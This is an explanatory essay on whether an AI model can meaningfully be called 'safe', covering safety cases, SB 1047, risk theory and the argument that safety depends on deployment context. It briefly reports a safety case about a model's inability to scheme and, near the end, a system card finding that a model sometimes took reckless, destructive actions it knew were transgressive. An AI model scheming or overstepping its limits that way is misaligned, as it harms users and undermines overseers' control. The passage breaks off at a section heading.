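# Whether "safe" is a well-defined property of a general-purpose AI model

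## The dispute over demanding proof that a model is safe

A general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is not built for one application. The same model can draft a letter, repair a program or work through a chemistry problem. Since about 2023, a number of AI researchers and legislators, and more recently some developers, have argued that a company should have to show that its most powerful models are safe before it trains or releases them. Critics reply that this requirement has no definite meaning, because a thing without a fixed use is neither safe nor unsafe in itself. The dispute is partly about policy, but the underlying question is what kind of thing can be called safe, and the possible answers are easy to confuse.

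### Model, system and deployment context

Developers make a general-purpose model in stages, described in the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that governments initiated after the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In pre-training, the model processes an enormous amount of text, images or other data while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its internal parts affect one another. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer. The result is a very large file of weights, which does nothing on its own.

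To get something usable, a developer combines the model with other components, and the combination is an AI system. GPT-5 is a model. ChatGPT is a system, made of several models of different sizes together with a chat interface, web access and links to other applications. Some components add ability. A scaffold, for example, is software around the model that manages its memory, tools and steps, so that it can carry a long task through instead of answering one question at a time. Other components are safeguards, meaning measures that lower risk, such as a filter that blocks harmful requests. (A safeguard can also sit inside the model, when post-training has taught it to refuse certain requests.)

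The deployment context is wider still, and includes the model's uses and users, the access rules, the safeguards and the environment the model runs in.

Suppose three companies license the same model. One builds a tutoring app for thirteen-year-olds, in which the model is told to give hints instead of answers and can't access anything outside the chat. Another sells a coding agent, adding a scaffold that lets the model read a client's code, edit files and run commands on the client's servers. The third sells hospitals a tool that reads patient notes and drafts a medication summary for a doctor to check. All three products use the same weights, but they are different systems because their instructions, tools and filters differ. Their deployment contexts also differ, because the people and the stakes do. An arithmetic error in the tutoring app wastes a few minutes of the pupil's time. A similar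 error by the coding agent may wipe a customer database, and in the hospital it may change a dose unless the doctor notices. The deployment context also includes staffing, which affects whether the doctor has time to notice.

The developer's own laboratory also counts as a deployment context, even though the model has no customers there. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's development and use into research, where staff train and test it inside sandboxes (computing environments closed off from the outside), internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and external deployment to people and organisations outside the company. During training, when OpenAI is least sure how the model will behave, the company relies on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gains broader access, the company relies more on the model's own behaviour and on controls in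 the surrounding system. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves from one stage to the next.

### Who asks for proof, and proof of what

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023; final version in *Science*, May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues rejected the idea that powerful AI systems should count as "safe unless proven unsafe", because of the limits of current testing. A test can show that a model has a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could contribute to severe harm if somebody used it. It cannot reliably show that the model lacks one, since a model that fails at a task in the test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after further training. They therefore placed the burden of proof on developers, who would have to "demonstrate that their plans keep risks within acceptable limits". Governments would set the limits and employ experts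 to check the demonstration.

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, asked for something close to this from developers: "a proactive case that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds". They borrowed the approach from older industries. In the United States, for example, the designer of a nuclear reactor must show that the expected frequency of core damage is below one in 10,000 years. For AI, they imagined regulators setting a numerical threshold for each category of risk, and suggested 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons as an illustration.

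Both of these wordings require the developer to prove something about its own plans or activities. The early text of California's Senate Bill 1047, proposed by Senator Scott Wiener in 2024, instead required a judgment about the model itself. The state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) analyzes the March version, which applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to models of similar ability. Before training one, a developer had to work out whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a "hazardous capability" or might come close to having one. The bill defined hazardous capabilities by a short list of very large harms, including mass-casualty weapons. The developer had to leave a margin for error, count abilities that would surface only after outside experts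 had modified the model, and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury.

A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model if it had cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down completely and a written safety protocol. It then had to test the trained model and hold the model back if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The definition of the determination does not mention any particular product, customer or place of use, and a developer would have had to make the determination before the model existed.

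The version that the legislature passed in August 2024 dropped that wording and instead required developers to take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling catastrophic harms, as Kohler and Klaus (2024) recount in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the *Science* paper's lead author, had defended the bill in August. "We cannot let corporations grade their own homework," wrote Bengio (2024) in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, pointing to medicines, aircraft and food, whose makers cannot simply vouch for their own products. He also stressed that the requirements were light, since the bill left developers to assess the risk.

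Developers have since taken up versions of the demand. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a post of 28 September 2026, that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning is training by reward, and "frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day, so the duty would begin well before release. Later in the year Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed that companies prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass a set capability limit. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a report in the Greek press, they left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what part governments might play.

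Not every proposal for regulation requires proof of safety before release. *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, in The Business Times, describes a draft bill that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, presented to US lawmakers in 2026. The bill would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and give independent evaluators access. On this account, the federal government could block a release if the model posed an imminent risk of certain severe harms, but developers would not have to prove the model safe first.

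### What a safety case is

The document in which a developer would offer its proof is usually called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the term's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases have since spread to fields as different as car-making, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

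A safety case starts from one top-level claim and breaks it into smaller claims until each rests on evidence that a reviewer can inspect. Google DeepMind published one in 2025 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top-level claim was that the model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims that conflict with its developer's intentions. Google DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm this way, and that, based on tests with stand-in tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short on at least one of these.

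The usual definitions of a safety case all require a system to be safe in a specified context, rather than safe in general. The UK Ministry of Defence, as quoted by Feakins and colleagues, requires a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". Two papers from 2024 that introduced many AI developers to the idea use similar wording. Clymer and colleagues refer to deployment to "a particular setting", and Buhl and colleagues, in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, refer to a system that is safe enough to deploy "in a given way".

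Specifying the context of a safety claim takes some work in practice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers wanted to know whether "AI model" in the top claim meant the language model alone or the model together with its scaffold, long-term memory, tools and guardrails. DeepMind had limited the case to "internal deployment", and the reviewers could not tell whether this meant some teams of researchers or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android.

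Writers on safety cases also disagree about when developers should start writing one. Buhl and colleagues advised developers to sketch a safety case while planning a training run, keep it up to date after release, and commit to deploying no future generation of systems until its case had passed internal review. Feakins and colleagues complain that most AI safety cases still concentrate on the moment of deployment. They point out that an aircraft is fit to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that its not having crashed in tests is only one part of the argument. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

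*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) supports the demand and makes developers responsible for producing safety cases. But it concedes that designing them "may not necessarily be straightforward" for general-purpose models, which have many interacting capabilities and show new properties in particular deployment contexts.

### Three strengths of the context argument

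Critics argue that the demand to prove a model safe is incoherent. They say that whether something is safe depends on what people do with it, who they are and what surrounds it. A general-purpose model has no fixed use, user or deployment, so the sentence "this model is safe" has no definite meaning. The best-known statement of this context argument is *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has separately made a similar point by comparing a model to an electric motor.

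People make three versions of the argument, which differ in strength, and the later sections test each one.

In its strongest form, the argument is that "safe model" is meaningless because only applications can be safe or unsafe. On this view, when somebody reports that a model is safe in a tutoring app, they have found the app safe, and the word does not describe the model's weights. If this is right, no redrafting could have fixed a bill that asked developers to certify a model as safe.

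On a more moderate view, "safe model" is an incomplete description. A chair cannot simply be "to the left", but it can be to the left of the door, and that is a true or false claim about the chair. Similarly, a model might be safe for thirteen-year-olds doing algebra under a tutoring app's rules. On this view, a demand for proof of safety is incomplete if it does not specify the context, but either the party making the demand or the one answering it can supply it.

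The weakest version grants that a claim about a model's safety can be meaningful and even true, but denies that anyone could settle it by examining the model alone. The answer also depends on how the model is deployed, including whether the coding agent asks for permission before it deletes anything, who can open an account, and how good the hospital's checks are. On this view, a regulator may sensibly ask for proof, but a developer cannot supply it if it has only tested the model.

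## What the word "safe" says about a thing

Engineers had to define "safe" long before there were AI models. A standard definition comes from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide for people who write safety standards. *Managing Inherent Risk* (2026), a paper on defence systems, quotes its definition of safety as freedom from risk "which is not tolerable". Risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity.

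Somebody who calls a ladder safe in this sense estimates how often people fall off such ladders and how badly they get hurt, and judges that risk to be tolerable. No measurement of the ladder will settle that judgment. According to *Managing Inherent Risk*, the guide treats "tolerable" as another word for "acceptable". Groups with different views can therefore all use the definition, but it gives them little help in settling a particular dispute.

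The same problem arises with self-driving cars. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on safety arguments for automated vehicles, calls "safety" an "open signifier" because engineers and the public appear to agree that vehicles should be safe but mean different things by it. The paper recommends that anyone who claims a vehicle is safe also define what counts as safe operation.

### Absolute and relative safety

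The word "safe" can mean that a thing's risk is low enough, which is relative safety, or that it has no risk, which is absolute safety. A public swimming pool with good lifeguards is safe in the relative sense but not the absolute one, because people do occasionally drown even in well-run pools.

"Safe" can mean free from danger or free from unacceptable risk, and official definitions exist for both senses. A glossary on the website of Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, includes an American definition of safety as freedom from the conditions that can cause death, injury or damage, which no swimming pool could satisfy. It also includes a definition from a standard that only requires a system to avoid unacceptable risk. Justice John Paul Stevens used the second sense in the lead opinion of a 1980 Supreme Court case about benzene in American workplaces. He wrote that "safe" is not the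 equivalent of "risk-free", since few people would call it unsafe to drive a car.

*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that the public may lean towards the absolute sense, and that some German legal writing does too. It warns that rules written around absolute safety could leave developers of automated vehicles unsure of their legal position, or keep the vehicles off the road completely.

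A law that required absolute safety of an AI model would have much the same effect. Its meaning would be clear, but nobody could comply with it. Bengio's and Wasil's groups avoid this problem by asking developers for relative safety, which means keeping risk within limits or below a threshold.

### What relative safety depends on

In many technical fields, "risk" has a narrower meaning than in Guide 51, namely statistically expected harm. The expected number of deaths from an accident, for example, is its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this usage in risk analysis to a 1975 American study of reactor safety. The usage encourages people to think of safety as simply the opposite of risk, so that a thing is safe to the extent that its expected harm is low.

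*Safety is more than the antonym of risk* (Möller, Hansson and Peterson, 2006) argues against defining safety as simply the opposite of risk. It agrees that safety depends on the severity and probability of harm, but adds epistemic uncertainty, meaning limited knowledge of whether the estimates are right. Möller's *Analysing Safety* (2005) had already pointed out that every evaluation of risk in practice is an estimate. Two machines with the same estimated failure rate may therefore differ in safety if one has run for forty years and the other for a week.

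*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated probability of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save, and that money would save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks the engineer should still include lifeboats, because the calculation may be wrong, and if it is, everyone on board may drown. The Titanic's builders trusted a hull with sixteen compartments, four of which could flood without danger, and supplied lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

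He adds that some things cannot be calculated at all. Drivers sometimes go faster in cars with better brakes, and it is hard to assign a meaningful probability to how people will react to a new design before they have used it. Engineers partly compensate by leaving a margin. A bridge built to carry twice the heaviest expected load may survive even if the engineers' theory of how bridges fail is wrong.

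Möller, Hansson and Peterson also considered whether control is part of safety, and left it out. But *Definition of the concept of safety*, from Quebec's public health institute (INSPQ), describes safety as a state in which people keep hazards under control. The case for leaving control out is that it matters only when it changes how likely harm is. If a lorry driver can override the automatic brakes, the lorry is safer only if he overrides them at the right moments.

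Hansson published "Safety is an inherently inconsistent concept" in *Safety Science* in 2012. One argument for that claim uses only the two senses of "safe" described above. People expect a safe thing to be free of danger. They also call many things safe, such as stairs and tap water, while knowing that hardly anything is free of danger. Together, these beliefs are inconsistent.

If uncertainty is part of safety, whether a bridge is safe can change when an engineer reads a new report on it, even though its safety seems to be a fact about the bridge itself. Möller accepted this and concluded that, strictly speaking, nobody can have an objective concept of safety. He proposed an "intersubjective" concept, which depends on shared knowledge, as the closest approximation.

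One reply is that these conflicts arise from imprecise language. Someone who says that the stairs are safe in the relative sense has given up the belief that safe things are free of danger, but can keep the other beliefs. An engineer can report the estimated probability that a bridge will fall and, separately, how good the evidence for that estimate is. Someone must still judge how much risk to tolerate. An EU-funded project, summarised on CORDIS, the EU's research database, concluded that this does not make safety a matter of opinion. It classed risk and safety as "thick" concepts, which both describe and evaluate, as "cruel" does, and held that the evaluation does not undermine the objective part.

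The reply works for people who say which sense of "safe" they mean and how much risk they will tolerate. It works less well when people use the word without specifying either. But if the unqualified word is inconsistent, it is inconsistent for bridges and stairs too, so this is not a special objection to calling an AI model safe.

### Hazard and risk

Atrazine, a weedkiller, makes rats sick in large enough doses, so it is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. Whether it is also a serious risk depends on how much of it people swallow. A column in Governing, an American magazine on state and local government, reported that an ordinary person would consume thousands of times less in a lifetime than the dose that sickened the rats. The health department in Columbus had calculated that atrazine and other pesticides in the local water would kill one resident every 208 years. If the city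 had 600,000 residents at the time, each resident's yearly risk was about 1 in 125 million. The columnist added that a death every two centuries is still a death, so the size of the risk does not by itself determine whether the city should tolerate it.

For atrazine, the hazard belongs roughly to the chemical itself, which stays toxic wherever it goes, while the risk depends on its surroundings. But engineers who study whole systems often define a hazard more narrowly, so that it depends on the surroundings too. Ladkin (1998) discusses the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state of a system that will inevitably lead to an accident when it combines with certain conditions in the environment. Ladkin's example is an aircraft flying below 28,000 feet over the Himalayas, where it could hit a mountain. An identical aircraft at the same height over the Pacific has no mountain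 to hit.

Ladkin thought that Leveson's definition of a hazard failed, and used an imaginary universe of three objects to show it. Two of the objects form the system and the third is its environment. In one arrangement, there is an even chance that the next change will be an accident. Because the accident is not inevitable, Leveson's definition implies that the system was never in a hazardous state. Ladkin also considered Leveson's definition of risk deficient. It combines the severity and likelihood of a hazard with how long the hazard lasts and the chance that it leads to an accident. Duration matters because, for example, an aircraft that spends an hour among thunderstorms is in more danger than one that spends a minute there. But this definition leaves out accidents that no hazard precedes, which a definition based on the probability of the harm itself would count.

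### How the law fills in the context

Legislators have long had to deal with products that are harmless in one use and deadly in another, and they have often required safety to be judged for a particular use. Under the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company that wants to sell a new drug has to show that it is safe under the conditions of use in its proposed labelling. The label gives the illness, the dose and the patients who should not take the drug. The regulator therefore decides whether morphine, for example, is safe for patients in severe pain at a stated dose, not whether it is safe in general. The answer can be yes even though a few times that dose may stop someone's breathing.

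American doctors may prescribe an approved drug for uses that its label does not mention, but the finding of safety does not cover those uses. The regulator also accepts more risk when the benefit is greater. It can approve a cancer drug that sometimes damages the heart, because the patients might otherwise die, but it would reject a hay fever tablet that did the same.

Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, a product is safe if it presents no risk, or only minimal and acceptable risks, under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. A drug company writes the conditions of use for its own drug and the regulator checks them, but a chair manufacturer has to answer for conditions it never wrote. If a chair collapses under a standing adult, the manufacturer can't defend it by saying that chairs are for sitting, because it is foreseeable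 that people will stand on chairs to change light bulbs.

Engineers set similar limits on what safety covers. The software product standard ISO 25010 defines safety as a product's capability to avoid endangering people, property or the environment "under defined conditions", as quoted by arc42, a resource for software architects. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a Chinese paper named after a word that can mean either safety or security, includes foreseeable misuse in safety but puts deliberate attacks under security.

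Hansson uses bridges to discuss how much misuse a designer should foresee. If a bridge collapses, people hold its engineers responsible. But people also climb on bridges, dive from them, throw things at passing ships, commit crimes in their dark corners and jump off to kill themselves. Engineers have traditionally not considered most of these problems their responsibility. Hansson notes, in favour of a wider responsibility, that designers can often solve problems that later users can't. But no designer can predict every use, so even in a statute, the word "foreseeable" leaves part of the context to someone's judgment.

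### The claim in full

These definitions and laws suggest a general form for claims about safety. A thing M is safe for a harm H, in a context C, over a period T, if

P(H | M, C, T) ≤ t

The left side is the probability that M contributes to H when M is in context C for time T. The right side, t, is the highest probability that people will tolerate.

H includes severity, the other half of Guide 51's definition of risk. A bruise and a death are different harms, so each gets its own claim and threshold, and nobody has to work out how many bruises are as bad as one death. *Definitions*, a chapter on safety terminology, describes a similar approach, in which a risk is a list with a separate entry for each type of harm, some measured in dollars and some in square kilometres of land.

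People can disagree about safety simply because they have different harms in mind. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, object to the habit of describing AI safety mainly in terms of catastrophes. They want the field to cover every kind of harm from AI systems, including bias and breaches of privacy. Someone might correctly call an AI product safe, meaning that it won't help anyone build a weapon, while a critic who has found it leaking medical records correctly calls it unsafe.

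The period matters because small risks add up. A risk of 1 in a million per year comes to about 1 in 20,000 over fifty years, so a house that meets the threshold for one year may not meet it for fifty.

An estimate of P is only as reliable as the knowledge behind it. To account for the uncertainty that Möller, Hansson and Peterson describe, one can require the highest plausible value of P, not just the best estimate, to stay below t. If t is one in a million, an engineer whose best estimate is one in ten million but who can't rule out one in ten thousand could not call the thing safe. *Remarks on statistical aspects of safety analysis of complex systems* similarly argues that a safety claim based on calculations of how equipment will behave holds only at stated statistical levels and for an assumed distribution of the conditions that go into the calculation. The claim may fail if operators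 run the same equipment under a different mix of conditions.

### When nobody states the context

In conversation, people rarely mention C. They say that a drug or a toy is safe, and the listener has to work out what they mean. There are three ways to read such a sentence.

Calling a thing "safe" may mean that it is safe in some context. The listener learns almost nothing from this, because practically any object is safe in a locked vault that nobody opens.

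Calling a thing "safe" may mean that it is safe in every context. Hardly anything meets that standard, because most things can do harm in some situation, as water does when someone drowns.

The third possibility is that speaker and listener share an understanding of which contexts count. This is how people normally use the word. A pharmacist who says a medicine is safe means it is safe when patients take it as the label directs. A listener who knows about labels will understand her, and her claim can be true or false.

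People who agree on the set of contexts may still disagree about how to combine them. In an invented example, a product has a million users across three contexts. The harm is a serious injury to the user, and the threshold is a yearly risk of one in a million for each user.

| Context | Share of users | Yearly risk to each user | Expected injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | 90% | 1 in 100 million | 0.009 |
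| Careless use | 9.9% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.99 |
| Reckless use | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |

This adds up to about two injuries a year among a million users, an average risk of about two in a million, which is twice the threshold. The product fails, although the risk to nine users in ten is a hundredth of the threshold. The thousand reckless users account for half of the expected injuries.

Suppose the manufacturer finds a way to keep reckless users out. The average risk over the remaining users falls to one in a million, which just meets the threshold. The product would now pass, although only its users had changed. It would fail again if some of the careless users became reckless. Even when the average meets the threshold, each careless user still faces a risk ten times the threshold. Whoever states a threshold therefore has to say whether it applies to the average or to each context separately.

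Averages cause another problem when a single event could hurt many people. *Definitions* warns that they mislead if extreme events matter most. Suppose each of a million users has a one in a billion chance per year of setting off a disaster that kills thousands. Each user's risk seems far below any reasonable threshold. But if the chances are independent, the probability that at least one user sets off the disaster is about one in a thousand every year. For a harm like this, C has to cover all the users together, because it makes no difference to the people at risk which user causes it. This is why it matters that recent AI laws define catastrophic risk in terms of harm to many people at once.

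### A knife, a bottle of bleach and a smallpox sample

A kitchen knife is safe in a drawer but not in every context, since people also stab each other with kitchen knives. The conventional context is an adult preparing food. Even there, whether the knife is safe depends on the harm. Cooks often cut their fingers, so it is not safe if H is a small cut and t is low, but it is safe if H is an accidental death. A manufacturer can reduce the cuts by making the blade blunter, but this makes the knife worse at cutting food. The EU regulation allows for such cases by accepting minimal risks that are compatible with the product's use.

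Household bleach does little harm to somebody who follows the label, so the foreseeable mistakes matter more than the intended use. Children sometimes drink bleach they find under the sink, and adults sometimes mix it with acidic toilet cleaners, which releases chlorine gas. Both mistakes are foreseeable, so the conventional set has to include them, and manufacturers add child-resistant caps and warnings. The cap lowers the probability that a child swallows the bleach, but the hazard stays the same because the bleach is just as corrosive.

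Smallpox has no ordinary use. After the disease was eradicated, countries stopped routine vaccination, and the known stocks of the virus are now in two high-security laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. A sample in one of their freezers may well be safe in the relative sense, but in 1978 Janet Parker, a medical photographer, died after catching smallpox in a University of Birmingham building that housed a smallpox laboratory.

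People still call the virus dangerous without naming any context, and other people understand them. They mean that very little would have to go wrong before it could kill enormous numbers of people, and that only a tiny probability of this is tolerable. They don't mean that it will do harm in the freezer. They can also compare it with bleach without fixing a context. An open container of live virus would be more dangerous than an open bottle of bleach, whether someone left it under a sink, on a bus or in a school.

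## The argument that a model without a context cannot be called safe

People can call smallpox dangerous without naming a context because the answer hardly varies from one context to the next. Critics who use the context argument think a general-purpose AI model is different, since the same weights can help a pupil with algebra or a criminal with fraud. Written out in full, their argument has three premises and two conclusions:

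1. Whether a thing causes harm depends on the context in which people use it.
2. A general-purpose model has no fixed context.
3. The model has no access to the context in which somebody is using it, so it cannot adjust its behaviour to suit.
4. Therefore "this model is safe" has no definite meaning.
5. Therefore it is incoherent to demand that a developer prove its model safe.

The argument needs the premise about access to context because a model that always knew who was using it and why, and declined whenever harm would follow, would be safe in every context. It could then be called safe without specifying one.

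### From valves to language models

The idea that safety belongs to whole systems comes from safety engineering. Its best-known advocate, Nancy Leveson, treats safety in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) as an emergent property, one that arises from how a system's parts interact. Inspecting a single valve cannot show whether a chemical plant is safe. Leveson calls statements about the valve's safety meaningless without information about where it will be used.

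One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The probable cause was a signal that the landing legs produced as they unfolded during the descent. The software interpreted the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the craft was about forty metres up. The legs worked as designed and the software met its written requirements, so engineers who tested each part alone could have passed both.

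In March 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied the same principle to language models in *AI safety is not a model property*, an essay in their newsletter, now called AI as Normal Technology. They objected to treating safety as something a developer can build into a model and test for, and gave three examples of misuse that this approach misses.

The first is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself is ordinary, and the harmful part is the web page or file, which the model never receives. A developer could therefore only stop its model from writing phishing emails by stopping it from writing emails altogether.

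Narayanan and Kapoor's next example is biological weapons. They argue that information on making pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or catching the disease, and spreading the result. Most questions a would-be attacker asks along the way are therefore general questions about biology, and a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to be sure of giving no help.

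Narayanan and Kapoor also consider a model that refuses to write anything false. A propagandist could still have it summarise a true news story and then add the misleading context himself. They cite research which found that true but misleading content on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about fifty times as much as false content did.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng took up the argument a few months later in *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024), a letter against California's SB 1047. He points out that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He calls the motor a technology and the blender an application, and concludes that "safety is a property of applications, not a property of technologies (or models)". Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. More recently, in *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, the software engineer Jeffrey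 Snover made the same point about a hard disk. A system that keeps the only copy of a hospital's patient records on one disk is unsafe, but the same disk can be part of a safe system if it holds one of many copies in three distant data centres.

Ng's main complaint about the bill, however, was that it might make developers liable if somebody used their model to cause, say, $500 million in damage. He called this "practically impossible for any AI builder to ensure". He may have been right, but he could judge the duty impossible to fulfil only if it meant something.

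The motor analogy also fits open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, better than hosted models, which customers reach over the internet. A motor manufacturer cannot see how a motor is used after selling it, whereas the developer of a hosted model keeps running the model for every customer and can filter requests, keep records or close an account. Ng notes that there is no known defence against users who retrain an open-weight model to remove its refusals.

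### How far Narayanan and Kapoor go

Narayanan and Kapoor write mainly about misuse, and think their argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and other failures. They agree that it makes sense to study the model itself when the worry is that people will rely on its bad legal or medical advice. They cite an investigation that found most models often gave wrong answers to questions about an election.

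They also allow exceptions within misuse. An AI-generated sexual image of a child is harmful regardless of its use, so a developer can train its model to refuse such requests without knowing the user's purpose. They say the same of copyrighted text that a model has memorised.

They originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model can't know whether the subject has consented. They added that many developers have their models refuse to generate any nude images, and that this tradeoff is worthwhile, unlike refusing to write emails. This suggests that a developer can sometimes prevent misuse without knowing the context, if it is willing to refuse a whole class of requests. The tradeoffs differ because refusing to generate nude images blocks less legitimate use than refusing to write emails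 would.

Narayanan and Kapoor still think testing is useful. They want red teaming, in which testers try to get harmful results out of a model, to give email providers and social media companies early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, so that these companies can prepare. They would prefer outsiders to do it, because a developer has a reason not to look for dangerous abilities. If it found that its model was good at hacking, it might have no way to fix this and would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

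Narayanan and Kapoor write that testers should not expect to learn whether a model can be misused, because "the answer is always yes". But if the question has an answer, it makes sense, and this is a difficulty for anyone who thinks that "safe model" is meaningless. The essay's three examples raise the same difficulty. They are good reasons to think that no useful model is safe from all misuse. If so, the claim that a model is safe from all misuse is false but still definite. The examples do not establish Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger claim that we have to specify a context before we can "meaningfully ask an AI safety question".

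They still think developers should bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since developers profit from the beneficial ones. In their view, the belief that safety is a model property persists because it is convenient. If it were true, a company could show that its model was safe enough to release, and would be liable only if that assurance proved wrong.

### The same premise with stricter conclusions

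Other critics agree that safety depends on context but want developers to prove more. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) discuss the military use of AI in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that assessing a system's "general" safety would be too large a task to carry out. They compare AI with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no standard test for vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, a model's good results on puzzles and generic tasks are no evidence that an army could rely on it to select targets.

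Khlaaf and Myers West object to developers setting their own limits on risk. They accuse AI companies of adopting the term "safety case" while leaving out the socially accepted risk threshold that a safety case is supposed to be measured against. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, technologists should estimate risks and leave others to decide which to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year per 10,000 people, which he took to be the risk people normally accept in daily life.

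They want democratic institutions to set thresholds for AI in a similar way. Assessors could then examine either specific uses or a deployment under a range of thresholds. In the notation of the previous section, Khlaaf and Myers West complain that developers leave out C, the context, and choose t, the tolerable probability, themselves.

David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, comes closer to calling claims about model safety meaningless, but he blames the lack of a standard. He uses the example of a metal rod, which engineers rate for a certain load, temperature range and length of time and can test against that rating. Nobody has written a comparable specification of what a language model must and must not do, so he thinks testing one for safety is meaningless. He wants such standards written, and he considers a model unsafe if its developer releases it without saying what people can safely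 use it for and checking this against a relevant standard.

One objection is that a rod will hold the same load whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. It would still be reckless to build a bridge without a standard, because the builder wouldn't know what to expect from the rod. Manheim's claim works better as a rule about the burden of proof, under which people should treat a model as unsafe until somebody has shown what it is safe for. Bengio and Hinton's group proposed something similar in 2023.

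### Whether a model lacks a context

Nobody in this dispute denies that harm depends on context, but the dependence can be too slight to matter. The boiling point of water depends on air pressure, yet boiling water scalds people in every town on earth. How much context matters for a model depends on the particular harm. An email that is harmless from a marketing department can do serious damage when a fraudster sends it, while a sexual image of a child is harmful wherever it goes.

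The premise that a general-purpose model has no fixed context is true over the model's whole lifetime. Nobody can list in advance everything people will build with it, and a scaffold written a year after release may let the same weights do things that earlier tests missed.

At any given moment, though, the context is often quite definite. During training, the model runs in its developer's sandboxes. After release, a hosted model runs under access rules, filters and terms of service that the developer chose. A developer that publishes the weights gives up most of this control, but the contexts that count are still easy to specify, since they include anyone with suitable hardware running the model with any modification and no filters. It is hard for a model to be safe in all of these contexts, and a very capable one may well fail, but whether it is safe still has a definite answer.

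### What a model can find out about its context

In 2024, many people used language models only through a chat window, where the model had little information beyond the conversation. Developers now sell agents that work for hours inside a customer's files. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the payments company Stripe had used the model to make a change throughout 50 million lines of code in a day, and that the model could improve its work by consulting its own notes. An agent like this receives a great deal of information about where it is running and what the work is for.

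In the phishing example, a criminal who asks only for a persuasive email reveals nothing about his purpose. But if he asks an agent to research the victim, write the email, build a fake login page and collect the passwords, the agent has all the evidence of a crime. He could divide the work among several accounts so that none receives the whole plan, but he would then have to do the planning himself, and he may have wanted the agent's help because he couldn't.

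On the other hand, the criminal chooses what the agent reads, so he can lie about who he is or put a forged letter of authorisation among the files. Some honest work also looks just like an attack, because companies pay penetration testers to break into their networks using the same steps as real intruders. In a post about Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic wrote that what separates the legitimate cases from the harmful ones is "context: who is doing the work, and under what authorization?" The company expects to block requests of this kind until it can better limit access to people it knows to be legitimate. So in 2026 a leading developer accepted much of what Narayanan and Kapoor had argued two years earlier.

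An account's history may be more informative than any single request. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for thirty days, partly to detect attacks spread across many requests. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argued in a footnote that an account with hundreds of queries is easier to judge than one query, and that an attack that has already happened may reveal what the user intended.

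However, this history usually goes to the developer's staff and monitoring software, and the model may never receive it. The premise about access can therefore be true of a model even when its developer knows much more. This matters because the law would demand proof from the developer.

A model that has the relevant information may still misbehave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that, in tests, the model behind Fable 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal workings indicated that it was aware at the time that the actions were transgressive.

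### Who may supply the context

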